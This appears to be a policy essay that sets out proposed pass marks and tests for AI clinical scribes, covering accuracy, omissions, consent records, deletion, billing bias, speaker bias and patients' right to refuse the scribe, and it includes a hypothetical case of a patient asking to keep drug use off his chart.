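A scribe's draft is faithful if it records what people said and did and omits nothing the next clinician would need. Testers would compare drafts with notes that clinicians wrote for the same visits. The scribe should pass only if testers can show, with 95% confidence, that the share of its drafts with a serious error, including omissions, is at most one percentage point higher than the share of clinicians' notes with one. If both shares were 3%, testers would need about 3,600 notes of each kind to have an 80% chance of showing this. A national programme could afford a test of that size.

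Testers would also have to publish their rules for counting errors. Fox and colleagues found errors in just over a quarter of one set of drafts under a strict standard and in nearly all under a lenient one, so a vendor that chose its own rules could pass almost any test.

Omissions deserve particular attention. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation that measured omissions at 3.45% of transcript sentences and hallucinations at 1.47% of note sentences. Since transcripts are usually longer than notes, omissions probably outnumbered hallucinations by more than these percentages suggest.

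Some facts are missing from a scribe's note because nobody said them during the visit. One Toronto doctor told Huang and colleagues about a note that left out a patient's metastatic cancer, which the doctor and patient both knew about but hadn't mentioned. A test of the scribe shouldn't count this as an omission by the scribe, but the clinician still has to add the diagnosis to the note.

There is no good evidence yet that any scribe meets this pass mark. Automated checks catch only some omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the most informative method listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A method that did this in a single step flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both did badly when the note still mentioned the missing fact somewhere else.

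### Sources and doubts

Every factual statement in a draft should link to the part of the visit that supports it, and the software should flag statements with weak support. Some true statements have no source in the recording. For example, the Toronto doctor who described the missing cancer also told a patient that a lump needed investigation, then typed the more worrying details after the visit. The software should label such entries as the clinician's own.

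*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to get both links and flags from the model that writes the summary. As the model produces each word, it gives different weights to different parts of the conversation. The method averages these weights and matches each word to the source sentence with the most weight. It then links each summary sentence to the source sentences that enough of its words match. If the weights are spread thinly over the whole conversation, the summary sentence gets a low score and the software flags it for the clinician.

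On written online consultations, the links scored 88% on a measure that combines the share of links that were correct with the share of correct links the software found. The flags were less reliable. With a model trained on medical data, 61.7% of the output was faithful to the source, and withholding the lowest-scoring fifth raised this to 72.6%. If these are shares of sentences, about 22 of every 38 unfaithful sentences still got through. The flags worked less well with a general-purpose model.

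*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested 14 models on questions about clinical guidelines, and testers could adapt its procedure for scribes. For each factual statement in a note, they would check that it has a link, that the quoted words appear in the transcript, and that those words fully support the statement. Software can do the first two checks, so their pass mark should be 100%. Human reviewers would do the third, with a pass mark of 95%. *AegisVox* (2026) makes the second check easier by instructing its note-writing model to copy each supporting quotation exactly.

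Testers could check whether the scribe flags doubt by covering important words with noise and requiring it to flag at least 95% of the gaps. Fox and colleagues found a case where a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies and the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A later doctor might then withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The note should have said that the answer was inaudible.

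A link to the transcript can also hide a mistake. If the software transcribes the doctor's "fifteen" as "fifty", the note and transcript will both show the wrong dose, so the link should play the audio too.

### Consent and examinations

A scribe's note should say that a patient agreed to something, or that a clinician examined or advised the patient, only if it did happen. Testers could check this by staging 300 visits, including phone calls, visits where nobody asks for consent, and visits where the clinician plans a test for later. A scribe would pass only if it made no false statements in any of them. It would then probably make false statements in fewer than 1% of visits.

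Some scribes on sale in 2026 would fail this standard. Fox and colleagues found invented examinations in notes of ten telephone consultations. Another note recorded a heart tracing as done that day when the clinician had not yet arranged it. One note recorded that the clinician had explained the risks of aspirin, when the clinician had only asked whether a previous doctor had done so.

Software rules can solve part of the problem without better AI. The appointment system records which visits are phone calls, so the software can remove the examination section from those notes. Only a person, not a template, should be able to record consent, and the software should timestamp the entry. These consent requirements would prevent the kind of false record that patients allege in the Sharp case.

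### Pausing, excluding and deleting

The patient or the clinician should be able to stop the recording immediately, exclude a passage already recorded, and have the whole recording deleted, all without giving a reason. To test this, an actor playing a patient could mention a street that doesn't exist and then ask the clinician to exclude that part. Testers would then search for the street name in the draft, the transcript, any letters and the vendor's systems. The scribe would pass only if the name was gone from all of these within 24 hours and from backups within 30 days.

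A pause button is simple to build, but deletion depends on the vendor. Sharp's vendor allegedly couldn't delete a recording immediately. According to Digital Rights Watch, Australian patients have no right to have such data deleted. Where the law doesn't provide this right, the clinic has to write it into its contract with the vendor.

### Billing, training and staff ratings

A scribe is biased towards billing if the money attached to a fact affects whether the note includes it or how strongly the note words it. Testers could run one recording through the scribe several times with different insurance details. The clinical content should vary no more than it does when the insurance details stay the same.

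A scribe that exaggerated every patient's illnesses would pass that test, because it would treat all insurers alike. So testers also need scripts with facts that clinicians consider equally important, only some of which affect payment. For the hypothetical 74-year-old woman on a Medicare Advantage plan, heart failure affects payment, but the tablets she skipped do not. The scribe should include both kinds of fact at rates within two percentage points of each other. Existing studies of billing looked at claims or compared codes with notes, so they can't show whether any scribe would pass. The health system also has to stop choosing between versions of the scribe based on how much revenue they bring in.

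To check for secondary use, an auditor could review a month's log of everyone who opened recordings, transcripts or clinicians' edits. Every entry should be either for the patient's care or covered by a separate permission. Canadian rules suggest that vendors can work within such limits. The law firm BLG reports that regulators in Ontario, British Columbia and Alberta effectively rule out training vendors' models on scribe data. In Alberta, even a patient's consent can't justify training on personal health information.

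Separate permission protects clinicians less well, because employees who fear losing their jobs may give it unwillingly. A law or union contract that bars managers from using scribe data to rate staff would be more reliable. It should cover usage counts as well as recordings, since managers can use either to pressure staff.

### Different speakers and new versions

A scribe should work about as well for a man with slurred speech as for a newsreader. To test this, people with different accents and speech impairments should perform the same scripts. No group's rate of serious errors should be more than two percentage points above the average, and the results should be public. Digital Rights Watch wants Australia's AI Safety Institute to test for bias and publish what it finds.

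The test has to cover the summary as well as the transcript. Digital Rights Watch cites a study in which case notes written by Google's Gemma model for social workers played down women's health problems compared with men's. Testers could look for this by changing only the patient's sex in a transcript and comparing the summaries. Current scribes haven't yet been shown to meet the pass mark for all groups. Until they are, a clinic should offer everyone the manual route, because offering it only to people with strong accents would treat them unfairly in another way.

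The vendor should give clinics 30 days' notice before changing the model, and an independent tester should repeat the tests before the new version reaches patients. Every draft should carry the model's version number. Some of the test recordings should be new each time, so the vendor can't tune the software to them.

A vendor may not control when its scribe changes. None of the Australian vendors that Digital Rights Watch reviewed disclosed which models they used, and the group thinks most adapt models made by larger companies. Those vendors would need their suppliers to promise them notice of changes.

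### What Ontario requires of the software

Ontario's privacy commissioner requires a person to review AI-generated health information for accuracy before it enters the electronic record, according to January 2026 guidance quoted by Atiku. In case a scribe saves text before that review, the software must also flag anything that has "not yet been reviewed" and prevent its disclosure until someone has checked it.

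A health system can test this by checking that an unsigned draft can't be sent to another clinic, an insurer or the patient's online account. This takes ordinary access controls, so health systems could meet the standard now. However, a strict block could leave an emergency doctor without a note, so clinics also need a deadline for review and a way to reach the clinician who saw the patient. The block also doesn't prevent a clinician from signing a draft without reviewing it carefully.

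According to BLG, the commissioner expects clinics, in addition to a block, to use less intrusive options where possible and to have vendor contracts that cover security, limits on use and the right to audit. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation from the commissioner's office, Minutti (2026) adds that clinics should be able to tell patients whether the vendor keeps recordings, whether data leave Canada, and what limitations the scribe has, including bias. Clinics can consider a public programme's assessment of a vendor but must still do their own checks. The same duties apply during a free trial.

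### A patient who asks to leave something out

A hypothetical visit shows how several of these properties work together. Marcus sees Dr Okafor about panic attacks at a clinic that uses the scribe for every appointment. She is about to prescribe lorazepam, a benzodiazepine sedative. He tells her that most weekends he takes oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, which he buys from a friend. He asks her to leave that out of his chart because his sister-in-law works at the front desk and could open it.

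Okafor needs the information because opioids and benzodiazepines taken together can stop a person's breathing. She decides against lorazepam and suggests another treatment. This protects Marcus today, but next month a doctor at another clinic could see "panic attacks" in his chart and prescribe a similar sedative.

A pause button can't remove what the microphone has already recorded him saying. Okafor excludes the last two minutes and keeps the scribe paused while they talk. The software has to remove that passage from the audio, the transcript, and anything it drafted from them, such as a visit summary or a suggested billing code for drug misuse.

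If the note template has a line for drug use, as many do, the scribe must also leave it blank for Okafor to complete. A scribe with nothing to put there might write "denies drug use", which would turn Marcus's request for privacy into a false and dangerous statement.

She suggests writing, "Avoid benzodiazepines and other sedatives. Speak to patient before prescribing opioids." She warns Marcus that another doctor might guess the reason, and he agrees. She types this herself, and the software labels it as her entry. She also asks the clinic to restrict who can open his chart, which addresses the worry that made him ask.

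If Marcus rejected even this wording, Okafor would have a harder choice. His right to stop the recording doesn't let him decide what his doctor writes, and she has a duty to keep a record that other clinicians can use safely. She could record the minimum and tell him before she signs. Another doctor might leave the information out if Marcus promised to tell anyone who prescribed for him, reasoning that a patient who feels betrayed will disclose less next time. Professional rules could reasonably allow some judgement here, but a clinician has to make it.

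The exclusion protects patients' safety as well as their privacy. About half of the patients in the New York survey expected to censor themselves about illegal activity if a scribe was running, and if Marcus had done that, he would have gone home with the lorazepam.

### Keeping or deleting the audio

Some of these properties conflict. A clinician needs the recording to check a doubtful sentence in the note, and a patient may need it to prove that the note is wrong. But as long as the recording exists, someone could steal it or use it for another purpose.

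Canadian regulators favour early deletion. BLG reports that Ontario and Alberta want clinics to delete recordings and transcripts once a clinician has validated the note. British Columbia wants voice recordings deleted after transcription unless there is a clear reason to keep them. Deleting after transcription gives the most privacy, but it may leave the clinician no way to discover that the software misheard a dose. Deleting after validation lets the clinician check the note against the recording, but the patient usually reads the note later, when the recording is gone. A patient in Washington state couldn't get her recording even through a court.

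A reasonable compromise would be to delete the audio automatically 14 days after the patient receives the note. The clinic would hold the encryption key, so the vendor couldn't listen. A health system that recorded a million visits a year would be storing about 38,000 recordings at any time, compared with 82,000 if it kept each for 30 days.

Patients could ask for earlier deletion, which many would want after therapy. Clinicians could ask too, but the clinic should first check that the patient doesn't want to dispute the note, because otherwise a clinician could delete the evidence of a mistake. Testers don't need everyone's audio, because they can use recordings of actors and of patients who have separately agreed. *AegisVox* is an attempt to protect privacy in long recordings while preserving their clinical content. Such methods might make longer storage safer, though disguising a voice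 wouldn't hide a story that identifies the person telling it.

### How many flags a clinician can check

Reviewing flags also takes time. Suppose a draft has 30 sentences and the software flags a fifth of them, the same share that Yan and colleagues flagged. A clinician with 20 patients would get 120 flags a day. At ten seconds each, they would take 20 minutes, more than the 14 minutes a day that Cleveland Clinic's scribe saved. Clinicians who see too many flags will probably start dismissing them unread, though a more accurate model would need fewer.

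The checks for omissions would be less of a burden. If 18% of drafts had an omission, as in the UC Davis pilot, the cheaper method would correctly flag about 1.3 of the 20 drafts and wrongly flag one. The more cautious method would correctly flag 0.9 and wrongly flag 0.4. These figures are optimistic, because the settings that worked on the test notes didn't carry over to notes from real vendors.

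*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes another way to limit the interruptions. Its software asks the clinician the one question most likely to fill an important gap, or no question if the draft is adequate. If each question takes 15 seconds, one per visit would take five minutes a day.

Clinicians could also check facts during the visit, while they still remember them. *FactsR* (2025), a technical report by the health-care AI company Corti, found that notes became more accurate and concise when clinicians did this. But checking facts on a screen takes attention away from the patient, which the scribe was supposed to prevent. Some Toronto doctors found even a live transcript distracting and stopped the conversation to correct it.

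A health system could start by flagging only drugs, doses, allergies and diagnoses. If fewer than half of the flags lead to a correction, it should raise the threshold for flagging or find a better scribe.

### What no model can supply

The most important protection is having staff who can document the visit without the AI scribe, which software can't provide. Ontario's commissioner wants patients who refuse the scribe to receive the "same or similar level of care". But Atiku found that few official documents specify who writes the note after a refusal or whether the appointment gets longer. Atiku therefore describes consent as partly a matter of the clinic's capacity.

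Writing notes manually for patients who refuse the scribe need not take much extra staff time. In a clinic where ten doctors each see 20 patients a day, a 5% refusal rate means ten manual notes. At six extra minutes each, they would take one hour in total. The clinic could lengthen those appointments or have an assistant type the notes. If refusals rose well above 5%, the clinic would need more staff time, but it would also have stronger evidence that patients didn't want the scribe.

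Health systems could test the opt-out route by having trained actors book ordinary appointments and decline the scribe. The actors should wait no longer than other patients and get visits of the same length. Clinicians who write their own notes should keep the same pay and jobs, and their targets should allow for the extra time.

Clinicians need time to review drafts, which only their employer can give them, and only a court, regulator or union can hold the employer to its promises. Patients also need someone who can answer their questions. When patients asked a Toronto doctor who could see their data, the doctor didn't feel confident answering in full, and a more accurate scribe would not have helped the doctor answer.

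### Whether a good scribe excuses compulsion

Hospital managers could use these properties to defend making the scribe compulsory, arguing that patients have no good reason to refuse one that passes every test. Ursin and Salloch call scribes a "tech-fix" for burnout, meaning a technical answer to a problem with deeper causes. A certified scribe could become a similar tech-fix for the loss of choice.

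The objection is strong because some reasons for refusing have nothing to do with how well the scribe works, so no pass mark can address them. The Toronto patient with a very sensitive problem still refused after his doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient didn't want anyone else to form an opinion or write a note about him: "He just wanted me to do it."

Supporters of the tests can reply that some people, such as an unconscious patient or a therapist under investigation for late notes, already have no real choice. These people would be worse off if no one demanded accurate notes until they had a right to refuse. Meeting a safety standard also doesn't normally replace consent. A surgeon must use sterile instruments and still needs the patient's consent to operate.

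Managers might ignore that distinction if a certificate covered only the software. A certifier could prevent this by testing the manual route too. A hospital would then fail if the actors couldn't decline the scribe, however accurate its notes were.
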